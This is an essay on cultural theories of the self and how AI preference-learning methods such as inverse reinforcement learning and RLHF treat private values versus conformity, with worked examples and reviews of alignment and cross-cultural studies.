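Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames, two philosophers of Chinese thought, reject the idea of a separate self. In *Confucian Role Ethics*, Rosemont (2011) describes himself as a son, husband, father, teacher, friend and neighbor, and as "the aggregate sum of the roles I live". He argues that once he has listed these roles and how they fit together, nothing is left from which to build an autonomous self. He says that marriage made him a different person, as did becoming a grandfather.

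On this view, the student has no real self behind her role as a daughter, so it would be a mistake to ask what she wants apart from that role. But she may also be a friend, a sister and the favorite pupil of a teacher who hopes she will become an architect. If these roles conflict, adding them up won't tell her what to do. Rosemont says she should do what is appropriate, given the particular people and the situation. She has to judge what that is, and her judgment may differ from her father's.

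Role ethics can also distinguish willing from grudging conduct. Rosemont says that people should carry out the courtesies of daily life "with both grace and joy". A daughter who visits her parents every Sunday but resents it has done what they expect without living the role well.

Role ethics is weak evidence for the second premise, partly because Rosemont thinks it describes Americans too. He suggests that we all use a different tone of voice with a parent than with a friend, and he calls the Confucian view a fairly straightforward account of our actual lives. If he is right, Americans are wrong about themselves, and the distinction between private values and conformity fits them no better than it fits Chinese people. *An Alternative to Individualism* likewise proposes judging role ethics as a philosophical project about what human beings are, instead of concentrating on how well it interprets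 early Confucian texts.

Second, Rosemont and Ames have political reasons for their reading. In a 2016 book, *Confucian Role Ethics*, they report finding many passages in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, about how people conduct themselves in roles, and none that describe these people as free or autonomous. But they also argue that societies have sacrificed equality and social justice for individual freedom, and that attributing individualism to the early Confucians would do them a disservice. This political argument may be a good reason to adopt role ethics today, but it isn't evidence of what people in ancient China believed.

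### What a culture teaches and what its members feel

Spiro's main objection is that researchers confuse a culture's doctrine of the self with its members' experience. Markus and Kitayama wrote that anthropologists and psychologists assume that ideas of the self can influence, "and in many cases determine, the very nature of individual experience". Spiro had once expected something similar, and he went to Burma partly to find out how people live when their religion teaches *anatta*, the Buddhist doctrine that there is no permanent self.

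After a few months he had to change his research plans, because the villagers he lived with didn't believe the doctrine. They felt that they had selves. They also hoped for a better rebirth, and asked why anyone should give up forbidden pleasures now if somebody else would enjoy the reward. Anthropologists who had studied only the scriptures would have been wrong about what the villagers believed.

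Spiro finds the same gap in other research:

- Ewing studied Pakistani women who depended heavily on their families and had little freedom to act independently of them. These women still clearly distinguished their own thoughts and feelings from other people's.
- The Gurung of Nepal disapprove of people who assert their own needs. McHugh found that they nonetheless think of each person as distinct and private.
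- Wikan attributed Balinese poise to fear of what offended people might do, including sorcery. After a guest had left, one woman asked her, "Did you see how I made my face look bright?" She had been furious.
- Wellenkamp and Hollan interviewed students in San Diego who had recently lost a relative. The students thought they should be strong and independent, but felt that part of themselves had died too.

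The last case shows that doctrine can mislead researchers in the West as well. An anthropologist who relied on American sayings about self-reliance would not have expected these students' grief.

Spiro chose the studies to make a case, and several of the researchers relied on psychoanalytic interpretation, which can let a researcher find hidden wishes almost anywhere. More importantly, much of his evidence shows only that people know they are separate from others, which Markus and Kitayama never denied. A Burmese villager may be sure she will be reborn as herself and still want only what her parents want for her in this life. The evidence from Bali is more relevant, because the woman with the bright face knew her feelings and her conduct did not match.

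### Distinctions drawn from within

Geertz's own fieldwork shows that the distinction between private values and conformity isn't purely Western. The Javanese he knew talked constantly about *batin*, the inner realm of feeling, and *lair*, the outer realm of conduct, terms they didn't get from Westerners. He describes a young man whose wife had suddenly died. The man greeted his guests with a fixed smile and apologies for her absence, and said he was trying to be "smooth inside and out".

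The Javanese distinction differs from the American one. The Javanese regard inner feeling as the same, at its roots, in everyone, so *batin* is not where a person keeps values that set her apart from her neighbors. The young man was trying to bring both realms into order, each by its own discipline, and he didn't think honesty required him to show his grief.

Japanese speakers distinguish *honne*, a person's real feelings, from *tatemae*, the position she takes in public because the situation calls for it. A junior employee may call her manager's plan promising in a meeting and tell a colleague over drinks that it will never work. Listeners often understand that *tatemae* may differ from the speaker's real feelings, so it is not necessarily deceitful, and keeping to it can be considerate. Someone can therefore recognize both in herself without thinking that she should act on her *honne*.

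Tada's study of a village in northern Japan, which Spiro also cites, suggests that people there feel a tension between what they want to do and what they must do. Village women usually explained their actions by their duties to their households and children, but Tada concluded that they often had personal reasons. She says that people sometimes resolve the tension by believing they are acting for the family when they are acting for themselves. This reverses the usual worry about silent dissent, because these women were doing what they wanted and explaining it as duty.

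Older texts also recognize disagreement and outward show. In the *Analects*, Confucius tells children to raise objections gently with their parents and to stay respectful if the parents won't listen. He also complains that people call it filial to feed their parents, and asks how this differs from feeding dogs and horses if there is no respect. In the *Classic of Family Reverence*, translated by Rosemont and Ames, he denies that obedience alone makes a good son, because a son has to speak up when his father is about to do wrong.

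In the Indian *Bhagavad Gita*, the warrior Arjuna has a duty to fight, but he puts down his bow when he sees relatives and teachers in the opposing army. Krishna spends most of the poem persuading him to fight. Krishna also calls a man a hypocrite if he restrains his body while his mind dwells on what he desires.

Spiro's warning about doctrine applies here too, because a scripture can't show how ordinary people in India or China felt. But it can show that somebody there distinguished private values from conformity long before modern psychology. These passages are less helpful for understanding personal preferences, such as a student's wish to be an architect. Remonstrance in the Confucian texts is mainly about a parent's wrongdoing, and Arjuna hesitates because he is horrified at killing his family.

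### Selves that relationships form

Feminist philosophers have developed a middle position called relational autonomy. Many of them disliked the ideal of the self-sufficient individual because it ignores the care that everyone depends on. But they wanted to keep the concept of autonomy, which helps explain what is wrong when a woman serves her family because nobody ever let her do anything else. They argue that relationships form a person's desires, her values and her ability to examine both. She is autonomous if she can use that ability to endorse or reject those desires and values.

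On this account, the first premise sets up a false choice, because the student's wish to please her parents can come entirely from her upbringing and still be her own. If her parents argued with her at dinner and sometimes let her win, they also taught her how to refuse them. She is autonomous if she can seriously consider architecture and still prefers medicine for their sake, but not if she never learned to question them, even if she is just as happy to enroll.

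Relational autonomy is close to autonomy in self-determination theory because both depend on endorsement. But some feminist philosophers add conditions. For example, they may require that a person trust her own judgment, or that the people around her treat her as someone whose opinion counts.

An oppressive family may also shape a daughter's ability to reflect, so that she sincerely endorses her own subordination. *Confucian relational personhood and oppressed agents* argues that classical Confucian thought can help address this problem because it places normative "checks" on roles and relationships. Remonstrance seems to be one such check. It would do little for a girl whose father beats her when she objects, but it would give others a Confucian reason to say that he is failing as a father.

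A check also needs a standard for judging roles. In an online discussion titled *Role Ethics and Criticism*, one participant describes the worry that Confucian roles serve a greater good, such as human flourishing. If so, people can ask whether it is good for a woman to be her father's obedient daughter, and the fact that she is his daughter doesn't settle the answer.

### Three claims of different strength

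Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if a distinction applied solely to people who think in its terms. Many descriptions apply to people who don't know the concepts involved; someone who has never heard of vitamin C can have scurvy. Geertz himself thought that anthropologists need specialists' concepts as well as local ones. A psychologist can likewise ask whether a villager would act differently if the penalty disappeared, even if the villager has no word for compliance. She imposes a foreign standard only if she also assumes that the answer matters as much to the villager's life as it would to her own.

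The charge of cultural bias could therefore mean at least three things.

One clear case from elsewhere is enough to refute the strong claim that the distinction between private values and conformity exists only in the West. Java, Japan, the *Analects* and the *Gita* all provide one, as do the wives and daughters in the Druze interviews who gave way to men whose demands they thought unfair.

The evidence best fits the middle claim, that people in many cultures draw the distinction but in different places. Americans often treat an obligation to a brother as outside pressure, while the Indians in Miller's studies often saw helping him as something they wanted to do. Javanese and Japanese speakers both separate feeling from conduct, but the Javanese do not see inner feelings as what makes one person different from another. Non-Western cultures also differ among themselves in where they draw the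 distinction. In *A Cross-cultural Perspective on Personhood*, De Craemer presents the central African and Japanese views as two variants, each rooted in a very different tradition.

Support for the middle claim still comes largely from anthropologists' interpretations and from what people say about themselves. Researchers could test it more directly by describing the same twenty acts, such as caring for a sick uncle or taking a job near home, to people in several countries and asking whether the person in each case was doing what she wanted, what she had to do, or both. If the middle claim is right, nearly everyone should use all three answers, but people should differ over which acts get which answer.

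The weak claim is that the distinction matters less to people's welfare in some places. Words and scriptures can't settle this, because they don't show how people fare. The students in Mumbai who were content with an assigned pen and the Ghanaian pupils whose parents made the decisions provide some support, but both findings are about who makes the choice. The evidence on whether people endorse what they do points the other way, since Chirkov and colleagues linked autonomy to well-being in all four countries they studied.

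Ewing's research in Pakistan suggests the same. Women there could do well with little freedom to act independently of their families, as long as they kept a sense of their own thoughts and feelings. According to Ewing, women without that sense suffered from depression and badly damaged self-esteem. But depression can also weaken a person's sense of herself, so the depression may have come first.

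## Do AI systems that learn values from people assume a separate private self?

An engineer who builds an AI system to learn people's values has to interpret their choices, which requires a view about private values and conformity. Most methods treat a person's choices as signs of what she herself prefers, apart from what anyone expects of her. Researchers do this out of habit, since the mathematics doesn't require it. But dropping this assumption doesn't settle what the choices mean, because a student who wants what her parents want can make the same choices as one who gives in to them.

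### How a system gets from choices to values

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system records a person's behavior and searches for the reward function that best explains it. An AI assistant can then use that function to predict what that person would want in a new situation.

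Because people are inconsistent, the system also needs a rule for how often someone takes the better option. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the rule that AI researchers use most:

chance of choosing an option ∝ exp(*β* × expected value of the option)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *β* describes how consistent the person is. If *β* is zero, she chooses at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably she takes the option she values most. With two options and *β* set to 1, this becomes the logistic rule:

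chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−net value of A))

The net value of A is its value minus B's. A net value of 0 gives a 50 percent chance of choosing A, 1 gives 73 percent, and 2 gives 88 percent.

Chatbot developers use the same kind of rule in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two replies to a prompt and mark the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which scores replies, so that applying the rule to its scores reproduces the raters' choices as closely as possible. Finally, they train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. Direct preference optimization, a newer method, doesn't use a separate reward model but still relies on such comparisons.

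### Where the private self comes in

Inverse reinforcement learning usually fits one reward function to one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that researchers often aim to recover that person's preferences about what would be best for them alone. The paper calls these preferences asocial because the method treats them as independent of other people's preferences and of social norms.

Training on ratings has a similar structure. Each rater typically judges alone, and developers combine the judgments afterwards. A rater who would normally ask her family before advising a cousin has no chance to do so.

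The choice rule also treats anything that the reward function leaves out as noise. In the pen experiment, 84 percent of the Americans and 62 percent of the Indians took their favorite. If the other four pens were equally attractive, the rule with *β* set to 1 implies that the favorite was worth about 3.0 more than each of the others to the Americans, but only 1.9 more to the Indians. A system that assumed both groups were equally consistent would infer that the Indians had weaker preferences, although their ratings suggested the opposite. If the system instead let *β* differ between the groups, it could infer that the Indians chose more carelessly. In either case, it could not infer that some of them had a reason other than liking, because its designers gave it no way to represent one.

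### Seventy-three afternoons out of a hundred

Suppose that the student had 100 free afternoons in the year before she applied to university. On each one she could help at a hospital, as her parents hoped, or go to an architecture workshop. She went to the hospital 73 times. An AI assistant that plans her week applies the logistic rule and infers that the hospital has a net value of +1 for her. That total has two parts:

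net value = liking + effect of the expectation

This total could come from a liking of +1 and no effect of the expectation, or from a liking of −1 and an effect of +2. In the second case, she would have gone to the hospital on only 27 afternoons if the expectation had not influenced her. Recording another thousand afternoons under the same conditions would give a better estimate of the total but would not show how much of it came from liking and how much from the expectation.

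Even if the designers somehow learn that the second split is correct, they still have to decide what to do with the 2. Suppose her parents go away for a week. They still hope she will go to the hospital, but they can't find out whether she does. The assistant has to suggest a plan for her free afternoon.

| Why she went to the hospital | Liking | Effect of the expectation | What suits her this week | Advice if the system drops the effect | Advice if the system keeps it |
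|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinciding taste | +1 | 0 | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Relational preference | −1 | +2 | Hospital | Architecture | Hospital |
| Endorsed duty | −1 | +2 | Hospital | Architecture | Hospital |
| Compliance | −1 | +2 | Architecture | Architecture | Hospital |

A designer who thinks of expectations only as pressure will drop the 2, and the system will suggest architecture. This is good advice for a student who was complying, since her parents can't punish her for an afternoon they don't know about. But a student with a relational preference would still rather go to the hospital, because her parents still hope she will. The system would steer her away from what she wants, while its designer believed it was freeing her from pressure.

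A designer who keeps the 2 makes the opposite error. The system gives the devoted daughter good advice, but it tells the frightened one to visit the hospital on the one afternoon when she could safely have stayed away. If she follows the advice, the system records another visit and assigns a higher probability that she likes going.

Records of afternoons when her parents still hoped she would go to the hospital but couldn't check whether she did would help test for compliance, as in the earlier test of choosing in private. If she still went about 73 percent of the time, compliance would be unlikely, but if she went only 27 percent of the time, it would be the best explanation. An ordinary log of her activities wouldn't show which afternoons met these conditions.

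### Can a reward function include other people?

Defenders of these methods can answer that a reward function may give value to anything its designers can describe, including the happiness of someone's parents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss functions of this kind, which give weight to other people's preferences. For the student, one might be:

her value for an option = her own liking + *w* × her parents' value for it

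Suppose, with invented figures, that her visit to the hospital is worth 0.5 to her parents and that *w* is 4. Going is then worth −1 + 4 × 0.5 = +1 to her, which is the value the assistant inferred from her behavior. So a reward function can represent a person whose wants depend on her family's.

Methods that describe each person separately can still take other people into account. *VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for personalizing chatbots that represents the desired values as ten numbers, one for each value in a well-known psychological theory. One of the ten is conformity. A high number would indicate that a user values conformity, but not whether she conforms willingly on a particular occasion.

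The more such terms designers allow, the more explanations fit the student's choices. She would behave the same way if the 2 came from her father's threat, so a system could fit the formula to her behavior and describe a frightened daughter as a caring one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that, without limits on its form, one can always find a function that gives the highest value to exactly what the person did. Sen made much the same complaint about economists who define utility by choice.

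Some duties are also hard to represent in a standard reward function, which adds up rewards moment by moment. A student who promised her grandmother that she would volunteer all year cares about keeping that promise, but no single afternoon shows whether she has kept it. Designers would have to include the promise in the description of every situation.

There is also a good reason to count only self-regarding preferences, which is to avoid counting the same wish twice. Suppose the assistant serves the whole family and chooses the plan with the highest total value. If it counts only the student's own liking, the hospital scores −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the assistant suggests architecture. If it counts her full preference, the hospital scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the assistant suggests the hospital. But this second total includes her parents' wish twice, once as theirs and once as part of hers. Designers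 may leave out her concern for her parents for this reason alone, without holding any theory about separate selves. The student could fairly object that this leaves out something she wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that adding other people to a reward function is only a partial solution. They distinguish following a norm because it is convenient from caring about it for its own sake, as a feminist cares about equality. This distinction is close to the one between compliance and endorsed duty. They also point out that some social influences are oppressive, and a weight such as *w* measures only how strong an influence is.

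Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in stages. The person judges the options by each of her values, combines these judgments where she can, and then decides. For the student, the system would record that the hospital scores badly on enjoyment and well on loyalty to her family, instead of only +1. It could also record that she has no settled way of weighing one against the other. This better describes someone torn between a duty and a taste. But the researchers concede that a system may not be able to learn these separate values from choices alone, and suggest that language models could supply some of the missing information.

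### Do raters report what they want?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people have misunderstood training on ratings. Raters usually say whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what they want for themselves. So developers are teaching the chatbot a standard for good replies, and the ratings are evidence about that standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) repeats this argument and adds that ratings capture only the moment when developers collected them, while users and societies keep changing.

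This is a good answer to the charge that such training treats ratings as private tastes, but the standard raters use can still be based on the idea of a separate self. Suppose the student asks a chatbot whether to study medicine. One reply tells her to ask herself what she would choose if nobody else had an opinion. Another suggests how to talk to her parents and reminds her what they gave up for her education. A rater who thinks in terms of disjoint agency will probably find the first more helpful, and one who thinks in terms of conjoint agency may prefer the second. Neither rater is reporting what they want for themselves, but their ratings teach the chatbot different ideas of good advice.

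Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend instead aligning AI systems with standards suited to their roles, but this has the same difficulty. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, who respects people's values and leaves hard choices to them. Some Ghanaian children took being left to decide as a sign that their parents didn't care, and some users might feel the same about an assistant that always hands the decision back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these standards, and favor many systems with different standards over one for everybody. An assistant in Accra could then differ from one in Boston, but this wouldn't help a daughter and a father who disagree about what good advice is.

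### How common are these assumptions?

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 about aligning AI with human values. According to the review, most of them treated values as belonging to individuals. Of the 94 papers, 79 percent did not define or describe values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 percent included some form of utility maximization. In addition, 91 percent did not specify which group of people's values they meant.

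The last finding is the most relevant here but the least reliable. At least two reviewers read each paper, and they agreed only 61 percent of the time on whether it treated values as individual or collective. Their kappa was .03, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a paper based values on preferences or principles, with a kappa of .47.

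The figure of 82 percent may be too high for alignment research in general. The reviewers collected work that cited four influential papers on training AI assistants and other systems with human feedback, and researchers who cite those papers are likely to use preferences.

Smart and colleagues also go too far in claiming that anyone who aligns a model by optimizing preferences must believe that values are individual, unchanging and reducible to one scale. A designer who includes the parents' wishes in the student's reward function is still maximizing utility. The review is better evidence that researchers seldom discuss such choices than that their methods rule them out.

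### Asking people to think about their reasons

Some researchers want systems to ask people about their reasons as well as recording their choices. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system that does this through conversation. A participant looked at examples of an AI agent's behavior, said whether each was, for example, respectful, and explained why. A language model then suggested features that may have influenced her and others she might consider. After she replied, it asked her about a case it could not easily classify. Another model used the whole conversation to predict how she would judge new cases.

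The researchers ran two studies with 30 people at the University of Waterloo in Canada. In one, 21 participants judged whether an agent gathering apples in a simple game behaved respectfully toward other agents' orchards. In the other, 9 judged moral dilemmas involving a self-driving car. The system predicted their judgments 9 to 12 percent more accurately than a version without the reflective conversation. It ran on GPT-3.5, an early model by 2026 standards, so the method matters more now than the exact improvement.

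In a system like this, the student could say that she goes to the hospital because her parents want her to. But she might not admit that she had been threatened. The Waterloo studies tested only whether the system could predict people's judgments, not whether those people had given their real reasons. The system also builds a separate model for each person, so it is more individual in form than training on pooled ratings, even though everything she tells it may be about her family.

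The assistant's questions could push the student toward one answer. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people partly form their preferences while those preferences are being measured. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants to long-term commitments and abstract values, and they want AI systems to influence people only in ways that people would endorse on reflection. If an assistant asks the student every week what she would do if she were free to please herself, she may come to see her parents' wishes as an obstacle. Asking what her family needs may teach her the reverse. A designer who wants to learn her reasons would do well to ask both questions and vary the order.

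### Who supplies the ratings?

Researchers often publish too little for outsiders to know whose judgments a system has learned. Smart and colleagues report that only 29 of the 94 papers they reviewed gave the number of raters, which was usually under 100. They also report that 77 percent of the papers that used human raters did not give a number. These figures are inconsistent. If the 29 papers were the remaining 23 percent, about 126 papers would have used human raters, which is more than the 94 reviewed. The number of raters also would not show where they lived or how they understood themselves.

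Ouyang and colleagues, who used human feedback to train GPT-3 in 2022, were unusually frank about whose preferences they had used. In a passage quoted by Smart and colleagues, they wrote that they had aligned the model with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites a review which found that research at the main conference in human-computer interaction, a neighboring field, relied mostly on WEIRD samples. It also cites a count of 3,286 papers published from 1990 to 2006, of which only 28 focused on culture. These figures describe research on computer users, not the people who rate chatbots, so they give a reason to ask who the raters are but don't show that the raters are WEIRD.

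Combining ratings can also hide disagreement. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer the reply that tells the student to consult her own wishes. The logistic rule gives that reply a score about 1.4 higher than the other. If the developers trained the chatbot only to score as highly as possible, it would give that reply every time, and students would never see the advice that a fifth of the raters preferred.

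Smart and colleagues also found that researchers increasingly replace human raters with language models, which are cheaper and faster. If those models lean toward one view of the self, they can pass it on to the systems they rate.

### Does a chatbot's advice depend on the language?

Before anyone rates their replies, language models learn from text written in particular societies. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT a large set of measures from cultural psychology in English and in Chinese. Its answers in Chinese were more interdependent and less independent than its answers in English. They were also less analytic and more holistic, meaning that they gave more weight to context and relationships. MIT Sloan reports the same pattern for ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

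On this evidence, a student who asks for advice in Chinese might hear more about her family than one who asks in English. But the comparison shows only that the answers differed between languages, so a model could be strongly individualist in both and slightly less so in Chinese.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute the finding. Language models can change their answers when only the layout of a question changes, which is a general reason for caution. Some models' answers also don't shift to match the language of the prompt. When researchers compared models' answers with American and Chinese survey responses in late 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to the American responses even when prompted in Chinese. The older GPT-4o could come acceptably close to either country's responses, depending on the language of the prompt and whether it asked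 the model to answer as someone from that country. Companies keep replacing their models, so each result describes the versions tested at the time.

A model's answers may also differ between languages for reasons other than culture. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, describes a *Nature* study that found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media had entered the text AI models learn from and could influence their answers about China. Researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The questions were about politics rather than families, but the results show that a model's answers in Chinese can reflect what a government publishes as well as what Chinese speakers think.

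The problem extends beyond state media, because much of the text that models learn from is what people were willing to say in public. A model trained on what Saudi husbands write under their own names could underestimate their support for women working, just as the husbands underestimated one another's support. Anonymous writing may be franker, but developers would have to know which texts were anonymous and give them more weight.

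A model that perfectly matched the average opinion of Chinese speakers could still give the student bad advice. She might write in Chinese and want to be an architect, or write in English and want above all to please her parents. One honest sentence from her about her reasons would be much stronger evidence of them than the language she writes in.

### What do people want from AI?

Ge and colleagues asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people to imagine an ideal future AI. Each participant read about one of six uses, such as managing a home or helping a team at work, and then rated how important it was for people to control what the AI does and to feel connected with it. They also chose one description from each of nine pairs, such as an AI with feelings or one without.

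| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control, from 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection, from 1 to 5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Preferred an AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Preferred an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Preferred an AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |

Chinese participants rated control as less important than the other two groups did, but their average was still well above the midpoint of 3. The groups differed much more on connection and on what an AI should be like. African Americans fell between the other two groups on connection and on most of the nine pairs, but their average for control did not differ reliably from that of European Americans.

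Ge and colleagues attribute the pattern to cultural models of the self. On their account, people with an interdependent self-construal expect their surroundings to influence them, so they are more comfortable with an AI that influences them. In a pilot study, Chinese participants were more likely than either American group to think that the environment should ideally influence the person. But the main study did not measure participants' self-construals, so Matsumoto's objection to the early research also applies here.

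The Chinese participants were also nearly nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and about 70 percent of them were men, compared with 46 percent of the European Americans. The differences in their answers remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The researchers excluded about a third of the Chinese participants and about a tenth of the European Americans for failing attention checks, but including everyone gave the same results. All the participants were imagining an AI, and people who have since used chatbots every day may answer differently.

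The survey measured how people want to relate to an AI, but not whose wishes they think it should follow. Someone who would like an assistant with feelings might still want it to ignore her parents' hopes when it gives advice. Researchers could ask about this directly by describing the student's hundred afternoons to people in several countries, explaining why she went to the hospital, and asking what a good assistant would suggest while her parents are away.
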